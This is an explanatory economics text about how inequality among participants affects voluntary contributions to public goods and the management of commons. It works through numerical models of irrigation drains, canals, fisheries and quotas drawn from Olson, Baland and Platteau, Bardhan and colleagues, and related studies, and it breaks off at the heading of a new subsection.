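Suppose a drain costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two farmers. If one gives nothing, the other can't gain by paying for it alone, since he would spend 10 to get 8. Both giving nothing is therefore an equilibrium, although the drain is worth 16 to them together. But if one farmer gives 5, the other does best by giving the remaining 5. Any division of the cost in which neither pays more than 8 is also an equilibrium.

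Economists call it a *coordination failure* when a group is stuck in an equilibrium although another would be better for all its members. The farmers here just need to expect the same thing of each other. Neither can free ride if the other pays only half, because the drain then wouldn't be built. Baland and Platteau think that small, close communities are unlikely to get stuck like this.

If the same total benefit is divided into 12 and 4, the farmer who gets 12 will pay the whole 10 if she has to and can afford it, as in the earlier example with a set-up cost. It is then no longer an equilibrium for both farmers to give nothing, so inequality guarantees that they build the drain. A division of 9 and 7 wouldn't help, because neither farmer would pay 10 alone.

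The guarantee does little to determine who pays. With stakes of 12 and 4, the larger farmer might pay anything from 6 to 10. If nobody can profitably pay alone, the people with the smallest stakes can even pay the whole cost. Suppose one farmer would gain 8 from the drain and five others would gain 2 each. In one equilibrium, the five pay 2 each and the large farmer pays nothing, which is the reverse of Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small.

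### When everyone gives the same or nothing

Contributions may also come in fixed amounts, like a day's work or attendance at a meeting. Baland and Platteau consider the case where every participant bears the same burden and adds the same amount to the group's benefit. Whether inequality helps then depends on the size of the average stake.

In Kim's village, each $10 payment brings $32 of extra crops, so a farmer will pay if she gets more than 31.25% of them. Four equal farmers each get 25%, so nobody pays. If three of them had a third each and the fourth had nothing, each of the three would get $10.67 back from her own payment, and all three would pay. Three is the maximum, because four farmers can't each get more than 31.25%. Concentrating the shares further would eventually reduce contributions, because once one farmer gets more than 37.5%, too little is left for two others to get more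 than 31.25% each.

Now suppose each payment brings $48. Four equal farmers get $12 each from it, so all of them pay. If one farmer's share falls to 20%, she gets back only $9.60 and stops paying. In this case, moving away from equality has no effect on contributions until someone's share becomes too small, and then it reduces them.

Baland and Platteau link this second case to a study by Easter and Palanisami in India and Thailand, which found that farmers were less likely to form water organisations in villages where farm sizes varied more. They also cite Eliana La Ferrara's finding that fewer people joined informal groups in more unequal villages in rural Tanzania. Both findings match the model's prediction for cases where equal stakes would be large enough to make joining worthwhile. Neither finding shows that the model's explanation is correct, since people in unequal villages may also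 trust each other less or want different things from the group.

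## Does more of the public good mean a better outcome?

Moving land to the farmers who maintain a canal improves the water supply but can waste some of the land. Bardhan and colleagues worked out when the gain outweighs the loss. In an earlier version of their paper, *Inequality, Market Imperfections, and the Voluntary Provision of Collective Goods*, Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2002) framed this as a question about land reform, asking whether a more equal distribution of land changes farm output by changing how much people contribute to irrigation.

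### Land and water

Each player *i* has an amount *w<sub>i</sub>* of a private input, such as land, and combines it with an amount *z<sub>i</sub>* of a shared input, such as water. Her profit is

*f*(*w<sub>i</sub>*, *z<sub>i</sub>*) − *g<sub>i</sub>*, where *z<sub>i</sub>* = *b* × *g<sub>i</sub>* + *c* × *G*

Here *f* is her rice harvest, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the effort she puts into the shared input, and *G* is everyone's effort added together. Each unit of her effort gives her *b* + *c* units of the shared input and every other player *c* units.

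A landowner can't sell her land, rent it out, or convert it into canal maintenance. Land and water are complements, so another unit of water is worth more to her if she has more land. Each has diminishing returns.

| | *b* | *c* | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | positive | zero | everyone |
| Pure public good | zero | positive | only the richest |
| Impure public good | positive | positive | the richest few, or everyone |
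| Commons | positive | negative | everyone (by using it) |

With a pure public good, the farmer with the most land makes the entire contribution, even if she owns only slightly more than the next farmer, just as the member with the largest stake does in Olson's linear model. With an impure public good, a smaller landowner may still contribute, because her own effort brings her extra water. She contributes if she wants more water than the *c* × *G* she already gets from the others' work.

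### Two farmers with two units of land

Suppose A and B have 2 units of land between them, the canal is a pure public good with *c* = 1, and the harvest is *w*<sup>¼</sup> × √*G*. The farmer with more land contributes until another unit of effort adds only one unit to her harvest, which happens when *G* = √*w*/4. If each has 1 unit, both want a *G* of 0.25, and the first row below assumes they split the work evenly.

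| Land of A and B | Provision | A's profit | B's profit | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.479 | 0.774 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.387 | 0.723 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0 | 0.354 |

Provision rises with each row of the table. Joint surplus rises at first, peaks when A has about 1.38 and B about 0.62, and then falls. In the last row, the village has its best canal, but joint surplus is less than half of what it was under equality.

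To separate the two effects, suppose A's land increases to 1.4 while provision stays at 0.25. Joint surplus falls by 0.016, because A's harvest gains less from the transferred land than B's harvest loses. Letting provision rise to 0.296 then adds 0.040. If A gets all the land, the transfer alone lowers joint surplus by 0.405, and the rise in provision adds only 0.009, since B has no land left to water.

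With a pure public good, a small move away from equality always raises joint surplus. When the farmers have equal amounts of land, a little more is worth the same to both, so moving 0.01 from B to A wastes only about 0.00001, while the improvement in the canal is worth more than a hundred times that. Bardhan and colleagues prove that perfect equality therefore never maximises joint surplus in this case. The waste grows with each further transfer, and in this example inequality is worse than equality once A has more than about 1.69.

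Transferring land from B to A makes B better off and A worse off, because A now does all the work. Even if A owned all the land, her profit would be less than the 0.375 she gets when they share the land and the work equally. If she had already been doing all the work when they owned equal amounts of land, her profit would have been only 0.25, so the move to 1.4 would make her better off and B worse off.

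In a larger group, the gain from inequality can be much greater because more people benefit from each improvement in the canal. With ten farmers and 10 units of land, joint surplus is 4.75 under equality. If one farmer has 5.5 units and the other nine have 0.5 each, joint surplus is about 6.38, and everyone is better off than with equal land and equal work.

But inequality only partly remedies free riding. If the ten farmers had equal land and could agree to contribute the amount that is best for the group, joint surplus would be 25. Bardhan and colleagues therefore call the best distribution of land "second-best", meaning the best available when nobody can make the farmers contribute more.

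### Equality within groups and gaps between them

Bardhan and colleagues find that, for any given number of contributors, joint surplus from a public good is highest when all the contributors have the same amount of land and all the non-contributors have the same, smaller amount. The non-contributors all get the same water, so diminishing returns to land make an equal division among them the most productive. Equality among the contributors also improves the canal. In the standard production functions with diminishing returns to scale, the amount of water a farmer wants rises less and less with each extra unit of land. So if a contributor with little land loses some to one with a lot, she reduces her contribution by more than the other increases his.

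The non-contributors here keep some land because they can use it productively themselves, unlike the members left with no stake in Ray and colleagues' simulations. The complementarity is also different, because it is between land and water, while efforts simply add up.

How large the gap between the two groups should be depends on how much of the benefit spills over to others. Suppose *b* and *c* are both 1, as when A's work on the canal brings her own field twice as much water as it brings B's. With the same harvest function as before:

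| Land of A and B | Contributors | Provision | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | both | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 1.4 and 0.6 | both | 0.653 | 1.305 |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | A (B is just at zero) | 0.632 | 1.265 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | A | 0.671 | 1.219 |
| 2 and 0 | A | 0.707 | 0.707 |

As inequality grows, provision falls while both farmers contribute, then rises after B stops and eventually exceeds its level under equality. Joint surplus falls throughout. A split of 1.8 and 0.2 therefore provides more of the canal than equality does, but leaves the farmers worse off overall.

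Equality is best in this example because much of the benefit of each person's work goes to that person. If *c* stays at 1, an unequal division does better only when *b* is below about 0.27. Bardhan and colleagues prove more generally that, with diminishing returns to scale, equality is best when *b* is large enough or *c* is positive but small enough, and is never best when *b* is close to zero. For values in between, they rely on numerical examples.

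This reasoning partly reverses for a commons, where *c* is negative and people's total use is already too high. Equality allocates land better, but it also increases total use, which is now harmful. A small departure from equality lowers joint surplus if users do each other little harm and raises it if the harm is severe. In *Inequality, Market Imperfections, and Collective Action Problems*, Bardhan and Ghatak make the less qualified claim that efficiency in the commons follows an inverted U as inequality rises.

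### When returns to scale are constant

If doubling both land and water doubles the harvest, the amount of water a farmer wants is proportional to her land, so moving land between two contributors changes neither provision nor joint surplus. In this special case, neutrality holds again for every division of the land in a commons or with a private good, because everybody contributes. With a public good, it holds only among contributors, and perfect equality is never best.

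Let the harvest be √(*w* × *z*), with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2:

| Land of A and B | Provision | A's profit | B's profit | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.06 | 2.19 |

Between the first two rows, A takes over B's work on the canal, and joint surplus doesn't change. By the second row, B has stopped contributing, so he can't offset A's further contributions by doing less. By the third row, both are better off than under equality. This can happen here with just two people, whereas in the earlier model, where people gave money out of their own wealth, a poorer person could gain in this way only if other non-contributors also gave something up.

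The effect of inequality on provision also depends on returns to scale in producing the public good. Karaivanov (2009), in *Heterogeneity, returns to scale, and collective action*, finds that greater inequality of resources raises expected provision if returns are decreasing. If returns are increasing, inequality raises expected provision when average resources are relatively low and reduces it when they are high. These results concern provision, so they don't show whether the group is better off.

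### What if farmers could rent land?

The argument depends on the assumption that owners farm their own land. Suppose A owns both units in the first example but can rent land to B at a market price that neither can influence. They have the same canal water, so extra land is worth the same to both only when each farms 1 unit. B therefore rents 1 unit from A. Both then want a provision of 0.25, and joint surplus is 0.75, whoever owns the land.

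If A owned everything, a rental market would therefore raise joint surplus from 0.354 to 0.75. If she owned 1.4, it would lower joint surplus slightly, from 0.774 to 0.75. When she rents land to B, she needs less water and contributes less to the canal, and the rent doesn't compensate B for that. So removing one market failure can make the outcome slightly worse while the free-rider problem remains.

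Neutrality also returns if players can convert the private input into contributions, as A and B could when they divided their 120 between private consumption and gifts. Suppose the two farmers have total wealth of 2 and can spend it on either land or the canal. With the same harvest function, a contributor wants total spending on the canal to be twice what she spends on her own land. If both farmers start with at least 0.5, each spends 0.5 on land and provision is 1. For impure public goods, conversion restores neutrality only with certain production functions.

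Bardhan and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that villagers often contribute labour, which they can't freely turn into capital. They also argue that the assumption doesn't require the land market to be missing altogether, only that a wealthier person can borrow more money or rent more land. As evidence, they cite Evans and Jovanovic's study of young American men, which found that people starting a business could use capital worth at most one and a half times their own wealth. This supports the general idea of credit limits but provides little evidence about how well land rental works in any particular village.

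The size of the loss from concentrated land is also an empirical question. Bardhan and colleagues cite an estimate by Berry and Cline that a more equal distribution of land could raise food production by 20–30%. If that is right, a better-maintained canal would have to raise production a great deal to justify concentrating land.

Whether the private input complements the public good or substitutes for it matters as much as the missing market. If the private input is a farmer's own well, she needs the canal less when the well is good. With a pure public good and wells that substitute perfectly for the canal, only the farmer with the worst well contributes, and nobody does if even her well is good enough. Moving some well water from her to a richer neighbour makes her work harder on the canal, so the neighbour gains both the transferred water and the extra canal water. Whether joint surplus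 rises depends on how much extra water is worth to someone who already has plenty.

### When cooperation depends on future gains

In this model, players choose their contributions only once. In *Inequality, Coalitions and Collective Action*, Bardhan and Singh (2004) study players who meet repeatedly. Each player owns capital that can't be transferred, and cooperation makes their work on a complementary shared input more productive. But any player can seize everything the others have produced, which ends cooperation for good.

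Returns to scale are constant, and cooperating players divide the shared input in proportion to their capital. Inequality therefore affects joint surplus only when it makes someone cheat. The poorest player is the most tempted to cheat, because she gains little from cooperating compared with what she could seize.

Suppose capital and the shared input have equal weight in production, and cooperation doubles what each unit of effort yields. If players value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, two of them can keep cooperating as long as the richer has no more than about 7.6 times as much capital as the poorer. If they value it at 80%, the limit is 2.25 times. A small transfer to the richer player that pushes the ratio past the limit can leave even that player worse off, because cooperation would end and their annual profit would fall by almost half.

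## How does inequality affect the use of a commons?

Inequality may help the users of a commons, because a fisher who is too poor to buy another boat can't use one to overfish. But inequality can also make it harder for the users to agree on limits for everyone.

In *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons*, Baland and Platteau (1997) assume that users have no rules and find that inequality can make the use of the commons more or less efficient. In *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II* (1998), they let the group regulate itself and find that inequality is an obstacle.

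### Eight boats in a bay

Suppose A and B fish in the same bay. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* now be the number of boats that fisher *i* sends out, and let *E* be the total. A boat can go out part of the time, so fractions make sense. Each boat catches 12 − *E*, and boats cost nothing to run, so a fisher's payoff is

*g<sub>i</sub>* × (12 − *E*)

The total catch is *E* × (12 − *E*), which peaks at 36 when six boats go out. If A and B send three each, each earns 18. But A would then gain 2 by sending a fourth boat, and B would lose 3. A's best response to B is (12 − *g<sub>B</sub>*)/2, and B's has the same form, so in equilibrium each sends four. Each boat then catches 4, and the total catch is only 32.

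Wealth has no direct effect here. If A owned 15 boats and B owned five, they would still send out four each. In the version of the model in their handbook chapter, Baland and Platteau let wealth matter only through capacity, which here is the number of boats a fisher owns. Suppose A and B own eight boats between them:

| Boats owned by A and B | Boats sent out | Total effort | Total catch | A's payoff | B's payoff |
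|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 7 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

In the second row, B has two fewer boats and A has two more, but A sends out only one more. If she sent out all six, total effort would still be 8 and each boat would still catch 4 fish. By keeping one in harbour, she gives up 4 fish but gains 5, because each of her other five boats catches one more. The more boats she sends out, the more of the catch lost to crowding is her own.

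The general proof uses the same reasoning. Let *a*(*E*) be the catch per boat, which falls as *E* rises. A fisher with boats to spare adds to her effort until

*a*(*E*) + *g<sub>i</sub>* × *a*′(*E*) = 0

The first term is the catch from a little more effort, and the second, which is negative, is the resulting reduction in her other boats' catch. Suppose a fisher who was using all his boats loses some to her, and she sends out as many more as he withdraws. *E* stays the same, so *a* and *a*′ do too, but *g<sub>i</sub>* is larger, so the left-hand side becomes negative. She would gain by sending out fewer. Total effort therefore falls whenever capacity moves from a fisher who is short of it to one who isn't.

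If both are short of boats, a transfer between them changes nothing. With three boats each, or with four and two, all six go out. Effort can't fall too far either, because even a sole owner with plenty of boats would send out six. Inequality therefore never lowers the total catch in this example.

Taking boats from a fisher partly removes him from the bay. Baland and Platteau show that each additional user raises total effort, even though the existing users cut back. When everyone has enough boats, one fisher sends out six boats, two fishers send out eight in total, and five send out ten in total.

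### Who gains from the smaller fleet?

B's payoff falls from 16 to 10 when he loses two boats, so the transfer isn't a Pareto improvement. A transfer can be one in a larger group. Suppose five fishers own two boats each. All ten boats go out, each catches 2, and every fisher earns 4. Then four fishers each transfer half a boat's capacity to the fifth. The four send out 1.5 boats each, and the fifth sends out three of her four boats. Total effort falls to 9 and each boat catches 3, so the four earn 4.5 each and the fifth earns 9.

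As with the poor people who gave money to a rich contributor, no fisher would do this alone. If only one handed over half a boat, he would earn about 3.4 instead of 4.

The gain comes from leaving boats idle, and in the model nothing is lost when a boat sits idle. In Bardhan and colleagues' model, by contrast, concentrating land means losing the rice that poor farmers would have grown on it. The argument also depends on poor people doing less damage when they have less equipment. But Baland and Platteau argue that someone who can't borrow in a bad year may overuse the commons instead, leaving less for the next year.

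Limits on the poor don't always protect the resource either. Poorer farmers in parts of India dug shallow wells or none at all. According to studies that Baland and Platteau cite, the water table then fell, which quickly drove them out.

### When restraint pays only if others join in

In the bay, restraint by one fisher encourages the other to fish more. For every two boats that B withdraws, A sends out one more, if she has one. Other kinds of conservation work the opposite way. Baland and Platteau (1997), in *Coordination Problems in Local-Level Resource Management*, begin by observing that conservation often has important returns to scale, so one person's effort achieves more when others also make an effort.

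For example, suppose two farmers can each build a barrier against soil erosion on their own field at a cost of 5. The first barrier saves them crops worth 8 in total. The second saves crops worth another 12, because water can no longer run around the end of the first.

If they share the benefit equally, neither will build alone, since that means paying 5 to get 4. But each will build if the other does, because the second barrier brings its builder 6. There are two equilibria, one with both barriers and one with none.

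Suppose instead that A gets 70% of the benefit and B gets 30%. A now builds a barrier regardless of what B does, since even a first barrier is worth 5.6 to her, while B never builds because even a second barrier is worth only 3.6 to him. The only equilibrium has one barrier and a joint surplus of 3, compared with either 10 or 0 under equal shares. Inequality therefore raises the surplus if the equal farmers would have built nothing, and lowers it if they would have built both barriers.

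Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan read the case studies in the first of the 1997 papers in a similar way. In some of the examples where the technology had decreasing returns to effort, inequality was associated with more conservation, but with increasing returns it could be associated with more or less. Their own two-period model of a fishery also has more than one equilibrium when the fishers are similar.

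### One quota for everyone

The analysis so far has assumed no rules. Suppose A and B, with four boats each, agree to send out no more than three each. Total effort falls to 6 and each payoff rises from 16 to 18, so both have a reason to accept the limit.

If A owns six boats and B owns two, a uniform quota of four boats each brings total effort down to 6. Only A has to cut back, because B already sends out fewer than four. The total catch rises from 35 to 36, but A's payoff falls from 25 to 24 while B's rises from 10 to 12, so A refuses. No other uniform quota would persuade A, because five boats is already A's best response to B's two, and a quota low enough to restrain B as well would leave A with less than 16.

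Smaller gaps in wealth can block an agreement too:

| Boats owned by A and B | Payoffs without a rule | Gain if effort fell to 6 | Gain from a uniform quota that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.4 and 3.6 | 17.6 and 15.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 3 | 20.3 and 13.5 | 2.3 | none |
| 6 and 2 | 25 and 10 | 1 | none |

In the first two rows, a quota of three gives each fisher 18. In the third row, A already earns more than that without a quota. Part of the decline in the last column is harmless, because unequal fishers overfish less to begin with and so have less to gain. But in the third row the fishers could still gain 2.3, and A would reject any uniform quota that achieved any of that gain.

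The 1998 paper generalizes this result. When a group has to use second-best instruments, such as the same quota or tax rate for everybody, inequality magnifies the effect of regulation on who gets what. If every user must gain, the efficiency gain from regulation therefore has to shrink as inequality grows. *The ambiguous impact of inequality on local resource management* (1999) draws the same contrast between voluntary contributions, where the effect of inequality is ambiguous, and regulation, where inequality tends to make the available schemes less acceptable.

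In the bay, the effect of inequality depends on whether the fishers can make and enforce an agreement. If they can't, a split of six and two gives a catch of 35, compared with 32 for a split of four and four. If they can agree only on a uniform quota, the catch rises to 36 for the equal fishers but stays at 35 for the unequal pair.

### The shrimpers of Texas

Differences in skill can divide users in the same way as differences in capacity. Johnson and Libecap (1982), in *Contracting Problems and Regulation*, blamed the Texas shrimp fleet's failure to agree on catch limits mainly on differences in fishing skill. As Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan explain the argument, every fisher gains the same amount from moving to a uniform quota, but more productive fishers lose more, so the best fishers could end up worse off.

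Johnson and Libecap thought that if abilities had been equal, "rules governing effort or catch would be quickly adopted". This is probably too optimistic. Equal fishers would all gain from a quota, but someone would have to check that they kept to it, because each would still gain by breaking it, as A would by sending out a fourth boat when both had agreed on three.

Baland and Platteau (1996), in *Halting degradation of natural resources*, give a numerical example in the section *The distributive effects of regulating common property*. One user's harvest is worth twice as much per unit as the other's. Without regulation, the more productive user earns 0.52 and the other earns 0.06. A uniform quota of 0.27 cuts the more productive user's payoff to 0.32 and raises the other's to 0.09. The efficient rule excludes the less productive user, who then earns nothing, while the more productive user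 earns 1. The more productive user therefore loses from the quota, and the less productive user loses from the efficient rule. If the values per unit are nearly equal, at 2 and 1.8, both users gain from the efficient rule.

A rule that excludes people can also fail because many users don't know in advance whether it will exclude them. The same section adapts an argument by the economists Fernandez and Rodrik. Suppose 100 users earn 10 each, and a proposed rule would remove 40 of them and let the remaining 60 earn 20 each. Thirty users already know they would keep their place. The other 70 would compete for the remaining 30 places, so each can expect only about 8.6 and votes against the rule. The proposal loses by 70 votes to 30, although 60 users would vote to keep the rule if it were already in force.

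Oil producers have had the same difficulty. Several companies often hold leases over one underground field, and each has a reason to pump before its neighbours do. They could avoid the resulting waste by running the field as a single unit. Libecap and Wiggins, in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied such fields in Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming between 1948 and 1975. Private negotiations failed despite large potential gains, because the leases differed and the companies had poor information about what each lease was worth. The same obstacles limited what governments could do by regulation.

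### Why not tailor the rule?

A could accept other rules. If A and B both cut their effort by a seventh, from 5 and 2 to about 4.3 and 1.7, total effort would fall to 6. A's payoff would rise from 25 to 25.7 and B's from 10 to 10.3. They could also adopt the uniform quota of four boats, with B paying A 1.5 out of his gain of 2. Each would then be 0.5 better off than without a rule.

Both solutions are uncommon in village commons, partly for lack of information. Under a proportional cut, each user's allowance depends on how much they used before, so everybody has a reason to exaggerate their past use. If skills and equipment are private knowledge, no scheme can give users the right incentives, be efficient, and also leave everyone at least as well off as under unregulated use. John Roemer proved this in 1988, and the same FAO book describes his result.

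People may also deny that they differ. Many Senegalese fishers told researchers that they were all equally skilled, and that anyone doing better than the rest had just been lucky for a while.

The other reason, Baland and Platteau argue, is that in many villages a right to use the commons is part of belonging to the community, so unequal allowances would suggest unequal status. Payments to some members look like an attempt to buy them out of their customary rights. In the example, the payment has the added disadvantage of going from the poorer fisher to the richer one.

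Uniform rules can nevertheless survive in very unequal places. In Japan between 1600 and 1867, villages with large differences in private landholding and political power treated households fairly equally on the commons. When a plant was scarce, a village might open the reserve for two or three days and let each household send one able-bodied adult to cut what they could. Patrols enforced the rules, and penalties ranged from ostracism to banishment. Unlike A, an individual who would have done better without the rules couldn't decline them.

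But the fact that a rule exists doesn't show that it works well. Baland and Platteau complain that field researchers often describe a village's quotas and penalties in detail and then assume that the village manages its resource efficiently.

Rich users can also help to create rules. Organising and enforcing a scheme is itself a public good, so people with a lot at stake are more likely to do it. In the Senegalese fishing community where limits on fishing effort worked best, wealthy older fishers played a major part in starting and enforcing them. In western Rajasthan, big landlords once charged grazing taxes, closed pastures in rotation and fined herd owners who broke the rules. The grass and trees survived, but the landlords also made poorer users do the maintenance work. Where the rich dominate decisions, they may choose rules that suit themselves. Baland and Platteau cite a study of sugar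 cooperatives in Maharashtra in which such distortions, and the resulting inefficiency, grew with inequality among the members.

Outside villages, a regulator can use instruments that compensate some users automatically. Ambec and Sebi (2011) modelled a commons whose users differ, and compared individual quotas with tradable quotas and with a combination of fees and subsidies. For the same share of users who end up better off, tradable quotas and the fee-subsidy combination reduce extraction more than individual quotas do, but individual quotas reduce inequality more. Ambec, Garapin and colleagues tested all three instruments in the laboratory in *Regulatory instruments to protect the commons*, and found that fees and subsidies were better at leaving the harvest to the most efficient users.

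Another way around the problem is to let joint management go ahead without everyone's consent. In *The Efficiency Gains from Coordinating Use of a Shared Resource*, Deacon, Parker and Costello studied an Alaskan salmon fishery where the regulator gave part of the total catch to a voluntary cooperative. Fishers who didn't join competed for the rest under the old rules. A skilled fisher who expected to lose from joint management could therefore stay out without stopping the others.

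### Cooperation among the rich

In Texas, the most productive users had the least reason to agree. In Bardhan and Singh's repeated game, the poor threaten cooperation because they are the most tempted to cheat. Bardhan and Singh also examine which groups could stay together if players can split up.

A cheater seizes the output of everyone else in the group, so a member's temptation to cheat depends on how much he owns compared with all the others combined. With the figures used earlier, and players who value next year's profit at 80% of this year's, a group is stable only if each member owns at least 4/9 as much as the others combined.

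Suppose three players own 50, 40 and 10. The first two can cooperate because the first owns only 1.25 times as much as the second. The third can't join them because together they own nine times as much as he does, and he can't pair with either one alone. Adding a fourth player would only increase what the third could seize. Cooperation is enforceable only between the two richer players. It doubles their profit per unit of capital, so the richest player, who owns five times as much as the poorest, earns ten times as much.

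A poor player could still cooperate with someone of similar wealth. For example, adding a fourth player who owned 8 would let the two poorer players form their own pair. Bardhan and Singh prove that if neighbours in the wealth ranking are close enough, there is always a stable arrangement in which people form groups by wealth and at most the poorest person is left out. Group size is limited even among equals. Under the 2.25 limit, three equal players could cooperate but four couldn't, because each would face partners whose combined capital was three times his own.

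Side payments from rich to poor can help sustain cooperation if they stop when the recipient cheats, because the poor player then has more to lose. A payment from poor to rich makes the poor player more likely to cheat, so he can't easily buy his way into a group. In one of Bardhan and Singh's examples, three players own 45%, 30% and 25% of the capital, and any two of them can cooperate but all three can't. The two poorer players both want to work with the richest. The middle player succeeds because he can offer a payment that the poorest can't credibly match. If the poorest paid that much, he would be too tempted to cheat for the richest to trust him.

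In the basic version of the model, larger groups are no more productive than smaller ones, so the rich gain nothing by paying the poor to join. In a real fishery, the rich might gain from doing so, because people outside the agreement can keep catching the same fish.

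## Why might middling inequality be the worst?

In the single-season bay example, inequality never reduced the total catch when the fishers had no agreement. If fish left in the water breed, each fisher also has to decide whether to wait. In Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's model of that decision, the total catch can be high when two fishers own similar amounts, low when one owns moderately more, and high again when one owns nearly everything.

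### Two seasons of fishing

Suppose two fishers, A and B, share a bay with *F* = 100 fish. Fish that nobody catches in the first season multiply by a growth factor of *r* = 3, so an untouched stock grows to 300. Each fisher's wealth *w<sub>i</sub>* is the number of fish they have the capacity to catch in a season, and fishing doesn't reduce this capacity. Their combined wealth is *W* = 300, and each wants to catch as many fish as possible over the two seasons.

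If they send out more capacity than there are fish, they divide the stock in proportion to the capacity each has sent. The model assumes that *W* is at least *r* × *F*, so they can always catch everything in the second season. That season is the last, so both fish as much as they can, and each gets a share *w<sub>i</sub>*/*W* of the stock. Their only decision is therefore how much to fish in the first season. The best total is 300, which requires both to wait until the second season, and the worst is 100.

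Suppose A waits. A fish that B catches now is worth one fish to him. If he leaves it, it becomes *r* fish, of which he gets his share. He therefore waits if

*r* × *w<sub>B</sub>*/*W* ≥ 1, or *w<sub>B</sub>* ≥ *W*/*r*

Here *W*/*r* is 100. The same test applies to A, so both waiting is an equilibrium only if each owns at least 100. If they do, a large enough transfer from one to the other eliminates this equilibrium.

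Now suppose B fishes with all his capacity. If A waits, *F* − *w<sub>B</sub>* fish remain and grow to *r* × (*F* − *w<sub>B</sub>*). If she fishes with all her capacity too, they catch *F* at once. She gets the same share in both cases, so she waits only if *r* × (*F* − *w<sub>B</sub>*) is at least *F*, or

*w<sub>B</sub>* ≤ *F* × (*r* − 1)/*r*

which is about 67 here. When both own more than this, it is an equilibrium for them to empty the bay immediately.

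When B owns less than 67 units of capacity, A waits whatever B does, while B fishes with all his capacity in the first season. Each unit of capacity that moves from B to A stays idle that season, and the fish it would have caught becomes three. The total catch is *w<sub>B</sub>* + 3 × (100 − *w<sub>B</sub>*), which rises by 2 for every unit B loses. If A owns everything, she waits because she gets all the growth herself.

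| Wealth of A and B | First-season catch | Second-season catch | Total catch | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 200 and 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 210 and 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 230 and 70 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 77 | 23 |
| 240 and 60 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 96 | 84 |
| 270 and 30 | 30 | 210 | 240 | 189 | 51 |
| 300 and 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

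This is the U-shaped relationship that Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan describe. The first two rows assume that A and B trust each other to wait.

In the third row, B would get 90 if both waited. But if he fishes while A waits, he gets 90 now and 30% of the 30 fish that grow from the remaining 10, for a total of 99. A would get only 21 by waiting alone, compared with 70 if she fishes too. So they both fish and empty the bay, although each would have got more if both had waited. This happens because B's share is too small to make him wait, and his fleet is big enough that A does worse by waiting alone.

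Moving another 30 from B to A would make both better off, because A would then wait regardless. A's catch would rise from 70 to 96 and B's from 30 to 84. With his remaining 60, B would own a fifth of the fleet but catch almost half of the fish, which resembles Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Moving 10 from A to B would be even better for both if they then waited for each other. But equalising transfers don't always help. If A starts with 240 and B with 60, moving 10 to B cuts the total catch from 180 to 100, while moving 40 could raise it to 300.

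### Can equal fishers trust each other?

Whenever it is an equilibrium for both fishers to wait, it is also an equilibrium for both to empty the bay, because a fisher who owns at least *W*/*r* must own at least *F* and so could catch every fish alone. If A and B have 150 each and A expects B to fish, she gets nothing by waiting and 50 by fishing. The total catch under equality is therefore either 300 or 100.

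If the fishers always ended up in the worse equilibrium, the total catch would stay at 100 until B's wealth fell to 67, and then rise. The U-shape would disappear, and inequality could raise the catch but never lower it. Equality therefore has an advantage in this model only if equal fishers can coordinate.

Baland and Platteau point out that the model works much like one with increasing returns, since each person has more reason to hold back when the other does too. The examples of the erosion barriers and the drain had two equilibria for a similar reason. In the single-season bay example, by contrast, A sent out more boats when B withdrew some.

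Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan distinguish between two problems. If both fishers own at least 100, they only need to settle on the better equilibrium, and a shared custom might be enough. In the middle range, B gains by fishing even if he is sure A will wait, so the fishers need a rule with monitoring and penalties, or some other change to the game.

A could make such a change herself by giving B some of her capacity. If she has 210, she can give him 10 and, if both then wait, catch 200 fish instead of 70. If they still fail to coordinate, she gets 67, so she risks little. If she has 240, she would have to give him 40. She could again catch 200, but she would be giving up a safe 96 and would get only 67 if they failed to coordinate.

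Enforcement can also help, depending on who has the power. If only A can confiscate the other's first-season catch, then with 210 and 90, B has no reason to fish early, and A is willing to wait because her share is large enough. If only B can confiscate, he still gains by fishing early himself, so they can't both wait in equilibrium. In this version of the model, where neither fisher can earn a living elsewhere, one-sided enforcement therefore works only if the richer fisher has the power.

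### How wide is the bad range?

The fishers are certain to empty the bay when the poorer one owns between *F* × (*r* − 1)/*r* and *W*/*r*. The width of this range depends on how fast the fish breed and on total capacity.

| Growth factor | Total capacity | B's share of capacity in the bad range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 25% to 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 22% to 33% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9% to 10% |
| 3 | 600 | 11% to 33% |

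In the first three rows, the fleet is just large enough to catch everything in the second season. Faster growth makes waiting worthwhile even for a fisher with a small share. When the stock only doubles, both fishers can wait only if their shares are equal. If it grows more slowly, no division allows them both to wait. In the last row, the fleet is twice as large as in the second row. A given share of it can then catch more fish in the first season, so B's share has to be smaller before A will wait alone.

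The model leaves out impatience, but Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan suggest that poorer fishers may care less about next season. For example, if B values a fish next season at only 80% of a fish now, a growth factor of 3 is worth only 2.4 to him. He then needs 125 units of capacity instead of 100 before he will wait. Impatience among the poor would therefore make small departures from equality more damaging.

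### More than two fishers

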